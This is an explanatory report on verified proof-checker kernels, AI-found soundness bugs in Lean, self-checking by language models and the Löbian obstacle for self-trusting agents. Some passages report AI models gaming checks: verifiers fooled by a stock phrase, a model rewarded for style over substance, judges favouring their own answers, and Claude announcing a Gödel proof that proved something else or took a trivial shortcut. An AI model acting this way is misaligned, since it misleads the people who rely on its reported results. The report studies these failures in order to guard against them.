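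While proving that their checker accepts everything it should, the project's developers found a mistake in Rocq's rule for reasoning by cases. The rule allowed a well-typed expression to compute to one that had no type. Rocq 8.14 fixed this by changing how it represents case expressions.

*Martin-Löf à la Coq* (Adjedj, Lennon-Bertrand and colleagues, 2023) proves normalization instead of assuming it, but for a much smaller theory with only functions, pairs, natural numbers, equality and one universe. Rocq's additional universes provide the strength the proof needs. The resulting verified checker always gives an answer, but it can't handle most of what Rocq users write.

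Lennon-Bertrand (2025), in *What does it take to certify a conversion checker?*, shows how much one can prove without normalization. The paper considers three claims about the part of a checker that decides whether two types or expressions are equal:

- if it answers yes, they are equal;
- if it answers no, they aren't;
- it always answers.

Normalization is needed only for the third claim. Injectivity of type constructors is enough for the first. For example, if "functions from A to B" and "functions from C to D" are the same type, then A is the same as C and B is the same as D. The second claim requires similar facts about expressions. Injectivity doesn't imply consistency, so Gödel's theorem doesn't prevent a theory from proving that its own type constructors are injective. Someone who wants to trust accepted proofs needs only the first claim, because a checker that runs forever is inconvenient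 but doesn't accept anything false.

### A checker for Lean, written in Lean

The official kernel of Lean is a C++ program. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents another checker, written in Lean itself so that Lean users can prove theorems about it. It can check its own source code and all of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. It leaves out a feature that lets proofs rely on the output of compiled code. Carneiro considers that feature "unsound by design", and Mathlib avoids it.

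Lean4Lean takes between 20 and 40 per cent longer than the official kernel:

| Library | Official kernel | Lean4Lean | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean's own code | 37.0 s | 44.6 s | 1.21 |
| Batteries (extended standard library) | 32.5 s | 45.7 s | 1.40 |
| Mathlib, including both of the above | 44.5 min | 58.8 min | 1.32 |

By comparison, Carneiro reports that MetaRocq still can't check Rocq's standard library.

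Carneiro couldn't have assumed normalization, because it is false for Lean. Andreas Abel and Thierry Coquand found an expression whose computation never ends, and their example also works in Lean. Carneiro still proved in 2019 that Lean's theory is consistent if standard set theory is consistent with certain very large infinite sets. So that Lean4Lean always stops, Carneiro made it report an error if its main functions exceed 1,000 nested calls. This limit is enough for all of Mathlib.

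### What Lean4Lean's proofs cover

Carneiro has proved that, for a fixed set of definitions, if the main checking functions accept an expression as having a certain type, the formal rules also give it that type. The proofs don't yet cover inductive types, which include the natural numbers. They also don't cover the function that adds new definitions and theorems, which every use of the kernel requires.

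The work also depends on the conjectures that type constructors are injective and that any two types of the same expression are equal. Carneiro published a proof of both in 2019, but it contained a mistake. The proof assigned a level to each typing argument and assumed that substituting an expression of level j into one of level i gives a level no higher than the larger of the two, but the level can be as high as i + j. Carneiro still believes the conjectures, and Lean's consistency proof doesn't need them.

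One attempted proof failed because of a bug in Lean. Every expression in Lean stores a 20-bit number that shows whether it has unbound variables, and this number can overflow. When it did, Lean displayed an error message but continued with the value 0, which means the expression has no unbound variables.

A similar fault affected the expressions that number the universes. If a variable u was wrapped in 2^24 layers of max(0, ...), which doesn't change its value, Lean wrongly treated the result as independent of u. One could then prove that universe 0 and universe 1 were the same. In Lean, universe 0 contains the propositions, and any two proofs of a proposition count as equal. Universe 1 contains the type of natural numbers. If the two universes were the same, the numbers 0 and 1 would count as two proofs of one proposition, and so would be equal.

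Lean's developers fixed the bug by making the program crash on overflow. However, Carneiro's proofs still assume that the stored number is always right, which contradicts the number's definition, since that limits it to 20 bits. The crash keeps real programs from reaching a case where the assumption fails, but the crash isn't part of Lean's logic. Anything can be formally proved from a false assumption, so the proofs won't be a complete guarantee until someone replaces the assumption.

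Lean4Lean copies the official kernel's method step by step and shares the expression data structure that contained the bug. It is therefore likely to repeat the official kernel's mistakes when both check the same proof. But because the two match so closely, proving Lean4Lean correct also provides evidence about the official kernel's C++ code.

The table below compares these projects. All of them also rely on the proof assistant that checked their proofs.

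| System | What is verified | What is assumed | What is left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| HOL Light, Harrison's first proof | Consistency without the axiom of infinity, for a model of the kernel | Ordinary higher-order logic | Definitions, details of OCaml |
| HOL Light, Harrison's second proof | Consistency with the axiom of infinity, for the same model | A larger type, I | Definitions, details of OCaml |
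| Kernel by Kumar, Arthan and colleagues | Logic with definitions, and a CakeML version of the kernel | A set-theoretic universe, if infinity is included | Compilation to machine code |
| Candle | An implementation of HOL Light | A set-theoretic universe | Operating system, hardware |
| Church's type theory, Benzmüller and Kirchner | Completeness, and consistency with and without infinity | Set theory, if infinity is included | Type variables, definitions, kernel code |
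| MetaRocq | A checker that accepts exactly what the formal rules allow | Normalization, correct tests of recursive definitions | Modules and several other features of Rocq |
| *Martin-Löf à la Coq* | Normalization, and a checker that always answers | Additional universes | Most of Rocq's theory |
| Lean4Lean | The main checking functions, for a fixed set of definitions | Injectivity, unique types, correct variable counts | Inductive types, adding definitions |

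## How have proof checkers held up when AI systems searched them for errors?

In 2026 several people, working with AI systems, found faults that let Lean accept false proofs. Some were in Lean's official kernel and others in the software around it. The results are relevant to a dispute about how to make checkers trustworthy. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, wants people to check each proof with several independent kernels. Lawrence Paulson, a co-creator of Isabelle, thinks kernels like Lean's contain too much.

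### The searches

On 22 July, Lean 4.32.1 fixed a soundness bug in the kernel that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Exploiting it required a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), such a program already had more direct ways to cheat.

A Lean proof can include malicious code that runs while Lean builds the proof. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends a tool called Comparator for proofs from untrusted sources, including AI-written proofs that nobody has reviewed. The user writes the theorem's statement in a separate file. Comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, which limits what the proof's code can do, and exports the result as data. Outside the sandbox, it runs this data through the kernel and checks that the proof establishes the user's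 statement. Hulin's bug didn't affect Comparator.

The next bug let Lean accept an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number N and repeatedly halve it when it's even or replace it with 3N + 1 when it's odd, you eventually reach 1. Ramana Kumar, one of CakeML's developers, published the "disproof" on 25 July, having produced it with AI assistance. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. Lean's developers posted a fix within an hour and released it the same day as Lean 4.32.2.

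*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) traces the fault to how the kernel processes certain complicated type definitions. The kernel could drop part of a definition during processing and so never check it. Nanoda did check that part, but a separate fault made it accept an invalid expression there. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda fault and a fix was already available, but the "disproof" passed a week-old version that lacked it. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen Chen's report.

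Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then searched Lean's kernel with an AI specialised in cybersecurity, and Lean's developers made six changes in response. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) classifies three of the changes as fixes for soundness bugs and a fourth as a possible soundness fix. Only one of these bugs could get past Comparator, and only if Comparator used no kernel besides the official one.

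Selsam's next three reports, which came from OpenAI's internal models, led to fixes on 21 August. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) describes them:

- To save time, the kernel stored its findings about which expressions were equal and combined them. Its answer to a question could therefore depend on what it had been asked before, and a crafted proof could use this to make two parts of one definition disagree.
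- When the kernel couldn't tell whether an expression was a proposition, it sometimes answered "no" instead of rejecting the expression.
- Lean's runtime, the support code that manages memory for running programs, used a counter that could overflow and corrupt the memory.

The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) notes that all three bugs needed deliberately constructed input. They matter to someone checking a stranger's proof, not to someone building only their own. But an AI system that tries anything the checker will accept may find such input by itself, even if no person intends to deceive.

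The security firm Trail of Bits found a fault outside the kernel while experimenting with GPT-5.6 for code review. Lean can run compiled code during a proof and accept the result, which is much faster than doing the calculation in the kernel. For one low-level text function, the compiled code gave a different result from the function's logical definition. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* shows how this mismatch led to a contradiction, and so to a very short "proof" of Fermat's theorem. Lean's list of the axioms used showed that the proof relied on compiled code, so a careful reader could have spotted the problem.

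### Does a second kernel help?

A false proof has to get past every kernel that checks it. In the postmortem, de Moura argues that the Collatz episode supports using independent kernels, because getting past both checkers took two unrelated bugs.

Paulson's post of 30 July on Machine Logic takes the opposite view. Paulson knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel missed. The post compares storing proofs for a second checker to towing a spare car everywhere and finding, when the first car breaks down, that the spare doesn't work either.

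Several such cases came to light within weeks. Nanoda caught all the mistakes behind Selsam's first six changes. It also rejected both false proofs that an OpenAI agent built from the fault in the stored equalities. However, none of these reports describes a bug that was first noticed because checkers disagreed. The AI searches found the bugs, but the reports show that a second kernel can block an attack, which is what someone checking an untrusted proof needs.

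Collatz aside, nanoda also accepted the false proof that exploited the test for propositions, because it had the same fault as the official kernel. Bailey wrote nanoda separately and in a different language, but anyone who implements the same complicated rules may make the same mistake.

Lean4Lean follows the official kernel closely, and Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* calls it "not really an independent implementation". Lean4Lean shared the bug behind the Collatz "disproof", but Lean's developers believe it doesn't have the fault in the test for propositions. If they're right, Lean4Lean would have caught a false proof that the more independent checker missed.

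The Lean Kernel Arena is a public collection of tests for Lean checkers. In late November, Lean4Lean rejected all 97 of the invalid examples but also rejected 7 of the 150 valid ones. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "kiota"* covers a newer kernel, written from scratch in Rust. Kiota gave no wrong answers but declined to judge five examples. Developers add tests to the Arena after discovering bugs, so a good score shows that a checker handles the known attacks but is much weaker evidence about attacks nobody has thought of.

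Having several kernels also doesn't guarantee that they are independent. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"* describes sonanoda as a modified copy of nanoda, so running both adds little protection against a fault in the code they share.

The online version of Comparator now runs nanoda by default, and by December it was running six kernel checks on each proof. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) wrote a misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture as a test, and all six checks accepted it, though the fault was in the statement and not in any kernel.

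### Why is so much in the kernel?

Paulson would prefer to have less to check. HOL Light and Isabelle follow a design that Robin Milner developed for an earlier prover, Edinburgh LCF. The kernel defines a type called "theorem", and the programming language ensures that only the kernel's rules of inference can create values of that type. Paulson, Nipkow and Wenzel note in *From LCF to Isabelle/HOL* that such a system doesn't have to store proofs, because a theorem can exist only if the kernel has already carried out every step.

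That saves a lot of memory. *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (Paulson, 2022) explains that running Isabelle on a machine with 32 GB lets six separate proof engines search for proofs at the same time.

Lean and Rocq do store proofs, and their kernels have more built in than Isabelle's. For example, the even numbers can be defined as the numbers one can reach from 0 by repeatedly adding 2. When a user enters this definition in Lean, the kernel generates the matching induction rule: if 0 has a property, and n + 2 has it whenever an even number n does, then every even number has it. In Isabelle, a program outside the kernel constructs the smallest set that contains 0 and is closed under adding 2, then proves the induction rule from the basic axioms. A bug in that program can make the proof fail, but it can't produce a false theorem. If Lean's kernel generates a wrong rule, users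 can prove false statements with it.

Bertrand Russell said that postulating what we want has the advantages of theft over honest toil, and Paulson applies this to kernels. He admits that the toil is "like breaking rocks". Someone has to write the programs that construct data types and recursive functions from the axioms, and those programs must run whenever a user makes a definition.

Built-in features also make calculation faster. Lean's kernel handles large numbers with GMP, an ordinary software library for arithmetic, while a kernel like HOL Light's has to justify such a calculation through many small inferences. A system that stores its proofs would have to store all those inferences, whereas Lean's kernel can repeat the calculation when it checks the proof. However, users then have to trust GMP. Versions before 6.3.0 have bugs that can make Lean accept wrong results in rare cases, and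 Lean's portable Linux releases used version 6.1.2 until August.

Storing proofs doesn't by itself require a large kernel, though Paulson suggests that only systems with stored proofs seem to need such large ones. Metamath Zero's proof files contain all the instructions for deriving its theorems, yet its checker has no built-in data types. Lean's kernel is large because of its type theory and the calculations that type checking can involve.

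Lean already keeps some of this work outside the kernel. It translates a user's recursive functions into uses of the induction rules that the kernel has generated, so the kernel doesn't need a separate test that the functions terminate, as the Lean Language Reference's *Inductive Types* explains. Rocq's kernel does have such a test, and Paulson reports that a number of Rocq's soundness bugs came from pattern matching with recursive functions.

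Nested types are a harder case. An example is a tree in which each node holds a list of smaller trees, so the definition of "tree" uses the definition of "list". The part of Lean 4's kernel that handles nested types, quoted in Zulip Chat Archive, creates a helper definition with its own copy of the list type. The bug behind the Collatz "disproof" was in this part of the kernel.

Lean 3 apparently translated complicated definitions into simpler ones before they reached the kernel. In a 2024 discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive, Lean's developers and users considered going back to something similar. Lean would give the kernel only the simpler definitions, then recover the properties that the user expects. In another discussion in the archive, one participant objected that users tend to run into the effects of the translation. For instance, if Lean can't translate an error back into the terms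 of the definition that the user wrote, the user has to make sense of a type they have never seen.

With a smaller kernel, the nested-type fault found in 2026 would probably have caused a failed translation instead of a false theorem. Of the 12 kernel changes listed for Lean 4.33.0, four concern types defined by listing their constructors, the features Paulson would move out of the kernel. A smaller kernel might not have prevented Hulin's bug, which involved a variable that should not have appeared in a finished definition, because small kernels have to handle variables too. Almost all the known bugs in HOL Light and its relatives involved renaming variables.

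The design Paulson prefers also depends on the programming language to protect the kernel from other code in the same process. A hostile author may be able to get around that protection. De Moura regards stored proofs as an advantage here, because a kernel can check them in a separate process where the author's code isn't running. Hulin and Selsam were searching Lean, so the number of bugs they found is weak evidence of how HOL Light would fare under a similar search.

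The two sides have moved closer in practice. Paulson recommends HOL Light or HOL4 to people who care most about soundness, and calls Candle, the verified version of HOL Light, "the ultimate". Lean's developers are working on both simpler kernels and additional ones.

### What a verified kernel rules out

De Moura announced two verified kernels in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (October 2026). The first, con-leche, is written in Lean and has a proof that any collection of definitions and theorems it accepts has a model in set theory, so no such collection can lead to a contradiction. Gödel's theorem requires such a proof to rely on an outside assumption, and this one assumes that the set theory is consistent.

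Anthropic's Claude wrote both con-leche and the proof, under close supervision by Joachim Breitner. The official Lean kernel checked the proof, and other checkers can repeat the work, which matters because bugs turned up in that kernel over the summer. The Lean Kernel Arena uses con-leche as one of its tests, and both Lean4Lean and kiota accept it.

Although con-leche is verified, it checks all of Mathlib with about 30 per cent fewer instructions than the official kernel, and takes about 100 seconds with eight threads.

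A proof like con-leche's rules out programming mistakes in the kernel, including the one that nanoda and the official kernel shared, but it doesn't cover the software underneath the kernel. The table shows which of the faults described above such a proof would rule out.

| Fault | Fixed | Nanoda's response to the false proof | Would a verified kernel have excluded it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variable left in a definition | July | Not reported | Yes |
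| Unchecked part of a nested type | July | Accepted, through a separate fault | Yes |
| Stored equalities | August | Rejected | Yes |
| Test for propositions | August | Accepted, through the same fault | Yes |
| Memory counter in the runtime | August | Unaffected | No |
| Compiled text function | September | Can't check such proofs | No |

The memory fault is the biggest problem for con-leche, which runs on Lean's runtime. Con-leche's proof covers its algorithm and assumes that memory holds what the program put there. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, then proved that the result, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. Con-ron relies on Rust's compiler and runtime, which are unlikely to have the same bug as Lean's. So independent implementations are still useful after verification, but now to protect against faults below the kernel.

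Anyone who accepts a proof that uses the compiled text function has to trust the compiler. The other kernels can't run Lean's compiled code, so people who want an independent check have to avoid such proofs.

No kernel can protect a computer that an attacker already controls. If a malicious proof escaped its sandbox while Lean was building it, it could alter the stored proof or the checker's report. Users of Comparator therefore have to trust the sandbox and the operating system beneath it.

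Lean 4.35.0 can run all these kernels with one command, along with a version of the official kernel that stops if it detects corrupted memory. But de Moura writes that the current way of running external kernels doesn't scale to very large developments. Mathlib has 2.5 million lines, Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has over 13 million, and one other project has more than 50 million. He wants checkers that can recheck only what has changed.

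People also have to run the checks. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45 per cent of them with Lean code. A month later, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) pointed out that nobody had yet systematically run the tests that AI-written Lean code needs.

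## What does a language model gain and lose by reasoning in a form that can be checked?

A language model is a program trained to continue text. It has no fixed axioms, and it may classify the same proof as correct one time and faulty the next, so it is not a theory. Gödel's theorem therefore doesn't directly limit how well a model can check its own work, although it still limits any logic in which the model writes proofs. We have to test models to find out how well they check their work.

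A model can check its own informal reasoning by rereading it, developers can train a model to check informal proofs, or a model can write formal proofs for a separate program, such as Lean's kernel, to check. Informal reasoning can be about anything, but a proof checker needs an exact statement in a formal language.

### Rereading one's own work

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed the same mistake in either the user's message or the model's own reply. For example, the user asked what 1 + 1 is and suggested 3, or the user only asked the question and Tsui wrote "The answer is 3" into the model's reply, then let the model continue. Other test cases used longer mathematical solutions.

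The models often corrected a mistake in the user's message but not the same mistake in their own reply. This "blind spot" averaged 64.5 per cent across 14 models without special training in long reasoning. At that average, a model that corrects 80 of 100 mistakes made by a user would correct only about 28 of the same mistakes in its own reply.

Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake removed 89.3 per cent of the blind spot, so the models had the knowledge they needed. Tsui attributes the blind spot to their training data, which contained almost no examples of self-correction. The data used to train reasoning models contains many, so newer models probably have less of this problem. But Tsui had planted these mistakes, and when Tsui presented mistakes that models had made by themselves as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent. They may not have known enough to catch the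 rest.

Lack of knowledge also explains much of the apparent bias of model judges towards their own answers. In earlier experiments, models choosing between two answers often preferred their own even when it was worse. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) repeated four of these experiments and added a control, which replaced the judge's bad answer with an equally bad one from another model. The judge often preferred that answer too. On average, the control accounted for 89.6 per cent of the measured self-preference.

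Some favouritism remained. On one set of open-ended questions, the three smallest Qwen2.5 models showed none, but the largest favoured its own bad answers by 11.9 percentage points.

So a second model of similar ability may not be a much better judge than the author. However, *QED* (2026), which describes a system that writes proofs for open problems, reports that a model often missed subtle flaws in its own proofs, even when it checked them in a separate session, and that the system was switched to a more independent check. But the paper describes no control like Roytburg's, so the flaws may simply have been hard to see.

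### Training a model to check proofs

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, ran into the same difficulty. When they asked a model to write a proof and then assess it, the model tended to call the proof correct even if a separate verifier easily found flaws. They trained it to do better in three stages:

1. **A verifier.** Experts gave model-written proofs a score of 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors or gaps) or 0 (fatally flawed). The verifier learned to list a proof's faults and predict its score.
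2. **A meta-verifier.** The verifier could predict the right score while inventing the faults. So experts also rated its reports, and a second model learned from these ratings to judge whether the reported faults were real. Adding its judgement to the verifier's training raised the average quality of the reports from 0.85 to 0.96, as measured by the meta-verifier itself.
3. **A generator.** This model writes a proof and then an assessment of it. The proof's score makes up 76 per cent of its reward in training, and the accuracy of the assessment makes up 24 per cent.

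If the generator writes a worthless proof and rates it perfect, it receives a reward of 0. If it correctly explains what is wrong with the proof, it receives 0.24, and a correct proof with an accurate assessment receives 1. The generator therefore gains nothing by overrating a worthless proof, provided that the verifier detects the flaws.

On the hardest problems, the generator started with 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times and revised the best for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks. Human experts graded the results. The model fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. When it failed to solve a problem, it could usually identify the real faults in its proof.

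Passing 64 checks is weaker evidence than it seems because the same model does all the checking, so a kind of fault it can't recognise will pass every time. Some of the paper's other results, such as the improvement from repeated revision, rely on the verifier's own scores, so they would not reveal such faults either.

Other tests of models as graders are less encouraging. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) had 20 models grade solutions to 2025 US olympiad problems after people had inserted subtle errors into the solutions. Two experts, grading independently from 0 to 7, gave the same grade to 58 per cent of the solutions and were within one point of each other on 85 per cent. No model agreed with the experts as closely as they agreed with each other. However, the test had only 48 solutions, and the inserted errors may not resemble those that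 models make.

A model can also learn to exploit its verifier. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on such errors, describes an experiment in which a single symbol or a stock opening phrase often made a verifier accept a wrong answer. This worked 80.6 per cent of the time on average against the older model Llama-3-70B, but only 6.0 per cent of the time against OpenAI's o1. In another experiment, researchers trained a model to score well with a verifier that grades each step of a solution. When they reworded the model's answers, 43 per cent of its gain in score disappeared, which means that much of what it had learned was style.

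### Does being easy to check cost accuracy?

Another approach is to train a model to write solutions that a weaker verifier can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this with grade-school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. Their prover learned to write convincing correct solutions and, in a "sneaky" role, convincing wrong ones. A smaller verifier learned to tell them apart.

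The resulting model solved about 60 per cent of the problems, while a model trained only to get the right answer solved about 80 per cent. Kirchner and colleagues called the difference a "legibility tax".

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoided nearly all of this loss by dividing the work between two models. A solver learns only to find the right answer. A translator then rewrites its solution so that a weaker verifier can check it, and must keep the solver's answer. Kim and Lee measured accuracy on 1,024 grade-school problems:

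| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver, trained only for correct answers | 57.0% |
| Solver followed by translator | 56.9% |
| One model trained to be both correct and checkable | 22.3% |

These were small, old models, and Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the translated solutions easier to check. They point out that the single model had to write its solution without reasoning first, which may explain part of its low score.

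The translator's text is a new argument for the solver's answer and may not reflect how the solver found it. Readers can still check the argument to see whether the answer is right, but it can mislead them if they read it to find out why the model gave that answer.

### What Lean covered in OpenAI's manuscripts

A model can also translate an informal proof into Lean. This doesn't weaken the informal proof, but the translation may fail or cover only part of it.

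In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, with results on 372 problems. About 45 per cent of the manuscripts include Lean code. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Chen (2026) reports in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* that OpenAI warned that results without a formal proof might contain errors.

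OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing 722. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. None of the three had Lean code. If the model had tried to formalise the faulty argument, Lean would have rejected the step with the wrong sign.

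The three withdrawals are less than 1 per cent of the roughly 400 manuscripts without Lean code, but this figure doesn't estimate the error rate because it counts only what OpenAI had found within a day. Informal proofs by AI can be wrong far more often. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) cites a test in which the best model, when asked to prove false theorems, produced a "proof" about 29 per cent of the time. Lean accepts no proof of a false statement unless it has a soundness bug. But a reader who trusted only results with Lean code would have to set aside more than half of OpenAI's release.

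Even when a paper comes with Lean code, the code may not prove the paper's main result. Xena, a blog about formalising mathematics in Lean, reports that for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't even state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper claims to prove a conjecture in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had never said that the code covered everything.

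The same question came up in December, when OpenAI posted six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. A space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure would disprove the conjecture. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted a proof for one such space. The papers claim more, including that there are infinitely many such spaces.

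### A valid proof of the wrong statement

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. Xena gives a false version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. It fails because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

People would notice that mistake because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a theorem easier is more dangerous. In 2022, according to a discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive, a reader noticed that one of OpenAI's formal problems had an f instead of a g. This made the problem much easier, and the model's proof was valid for this version but not for the intended problem.

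Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu, in *ProofGate*, checked whether formal statements matched the original problems in 635 published proofs by two AI provers, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover. All 635 proofs passed Lean's kernel, though 11 relied on compiled code. But on one set of competition problems, an automatic comparison flagged mismatches in 15.2 per cent of the statements that DeepSeek's system had proved. The comparison only estimates how similar two texts are in meaning, so some flags may be wrong. The overall rate of flagged mismatches is within 1.2 percentage points of a rate that experts had found.

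*Auto formalisation of Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem in Binary Recursive Arithmetic* (Coquand, 2026) describes using Anthropic's Claude to formalise Gödel's theorem in the proof assistant Agda. Claude first worked alone for several days from a paper that contained a false theorem. When it couldn't prove the false theorem, it announced another route to Gödel's result, but the statement it had proved had little to do with Gödel's.

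For the next attempt, Coquand switched to lecture notes from 1963. The proof needs a function that lists a theory's theorems. The notes required the list to include every theorem but didn't rule out other sentences, so a list that wrongly includes 0 = 1 meets the requirement. The theory can then refute the sentence "0 = 1 is not on the list" by calculation, so if it also proves that sentence, it is inconsistent. This looks like Gödel's theorem but is true for a trivial reason. Claude used this shortcut, and Agda couldn't have caught the problem because the proof was valid.

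Coquand noticed and had Claude start from a stronger specification. The final version proves the real theorem in about 50,000 lines, all written by Claude.

### Who checks the definitions?

Coquand could recognise a wrong version of Gödel's theorem because its statement is fairly short. Other statements depend on long chains of definitions. Xena reports that just stating the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, currently takes more than 10,000 lines on top of Lean's main library.

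The company Axiom has formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups. The definitions its statement depends on take up about 5,600 lines, and Xena hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions for the 26 exceptional cases, called the sporadic groups.

According to Xena, the proof itself is by far the best evidence that the statement is right. If a faulty definition had left a group off the list, the theorem would be false and Axiom's system couldn't have proved it. But the proof doesn't rule out a definition that is too broad, because letting extra groups onto the list would make the theorem weaker but still provable.

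Another way to test a definition is to prove familiar facts about it. People can also agree on a statement before anyone tries to prove it. For example, lean-eval's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard* uses hard but mostly solved problems that reviewers check before adding them. Most of the problems use definitions from Lean's main library, with at most a page or so of extra setup. Axiom's prover leads the ranking with 264 problems solved.

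This is harder for new research. In a discussion started by Rute's *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (2025), Timothy Chow remarked that mathematicians can prepare a formal statement of a famous conjecture in advance, but not of every lemma in every new paper. An average referee would struggle to confirm that such a lemma matches its Lean version, even if the author is honest.

Faulty definitions can also spread, because later work builds on them. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) welcome AI's skill at formal proof but warn that formalising everything quickly and badly would probably do lasting damage.

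### Reasoning with no adequate formal statement

With enough work, mathematicians can supply the definitions that Lean still lacks. In medicine, history or forecasting, however, most of the doubt is about the premises, and a proof checker cannot establish whether those are true. If a model concludes that a new drug is probably causing a patient's cough, one could formalise the probability calculation, but it would still depend on unproven claims about how common the side effect is and how accurate the patient's account is. The theorem about the CakeML compiler also depends on a premise about the world, its model of the processor, but engineers can test that model thoroughly.

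Other claims, such as "this summary is fair" or "this program is easy to use", have no agreed criteria. A developer can substitute an exact test, such as whether the summary mentions every main argument, but an unfair summary can pass it.

Exact criteria can also leave out something obvious. A program that always returns an empty list meets the requirement that its output be in order, so the specification of a sorting program must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. Any programmer would know to add that, but nobody has a complete list of what to add to a criterion like "act in the user's interest".

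For these kinds of reasoning, developers can still train a verifier, as Shao and colleagues did for informal proofs. But their verifier learned from experts' scores, and even olympiad graders with a detailed marking scheme gave the same score only 58 per cent of the time. Where experts disagree more, their scores will be less reliable for training and testing a verifier.

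## Can an agent trust its own reasoning, or a successor that reasons as it does?

In a 2013 draft paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff asked how an agent that acts only on proofs could decide to build another agent like itself. A program that rewrites its own code faces this decision, and so does one that just keeps running, because its future self is a kind of successor. The obvious justification needs a reflection principle for the agent's own proof system, which Löb's theorem prevents that system from proving if it is consistent.

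### The Löbian obstacle

Suppose that an agent does something only after finding a proof in a theory T that it is safe. Write Safe(b) for "action b will not cause an accident". The agent, which we will call the parent, could build a child that follows the same rule and uses the same theory but finds proofs much faster. Building the child is also an action, so the parent first has to prove that it's safe. The natural argument is:

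1. The child's program lets it do b only after it finds a proof of Safe(b) in T.
2. So if the child does b, then □Safe(b).
3. If □Safe(b), then Safe(b).
4. So nothing the child does will cause an accident.

The parent can prove steps 1 and 2 by examining the child's program. But by Löb's theorem, T proves step 3 for a particular b only if it already proves Safe(b). The argument needs step 3 for every action the child might consider, so T would have to prove that all of these actions are safe, including cutting a car's brakes.

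LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* calls this the Löbian obstacle. Agents "tile" if each can approve a successor of the same kind, the way identical tiles cover a floor.

The parent could avoid step 3 by working out exactly what the child will do and proving each action safe, but then it would gain nothing from the child's greater ability. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore required the parent to reason about the child's actions only in general terms, which they called the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge.

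If the child sends the parent a finished proof of Safe(b), the parent can check every line, just as a Lean user can check a proof from an untrusted program. So an agent can safely delegate the search for proofs. The obstacle arises when the parent has to approve a child that will act on proofs nobody else has checked.

The logics that economists and computer scientists use to model knowledge have a similar problem. They typically include an axiom that whatever an agent knows is true, which has the same form as step 3. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent if they allow self-referring sentences, and proposes two weaker logics that avoid this.

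### Relaxing the rule for action

One could change the agent's rule for acting instead of its theory. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, describes a machine that learns that its own system proves a sentence but still can't infer that sentence. Weaver notes that changing when the machine may act easily handles simple cases like this. For instance, the machine could act when it proves either Safe(b) or □Safe(b).

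The child then needs the same relaxed rule, so the parent has to allow for □□Safe(b), and so on. Suppose that both may act with any number of boxes in front of Safe(b). The parent now knows that if the child does b, T proves "for some k, Safe(b) holds with k boxes in front". To satisfy its own rule, the parent needs to know that such a k exists, and inferring this from T's proof that one exists requires reflection again.

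Weaver's solution adds a predicate for "assertible" to PA. If such a system is right about arithmetic, it effectively verifies its own soundness. In return, its users give up the assumption that every sentence is either assertible or not.

### Chains of theories

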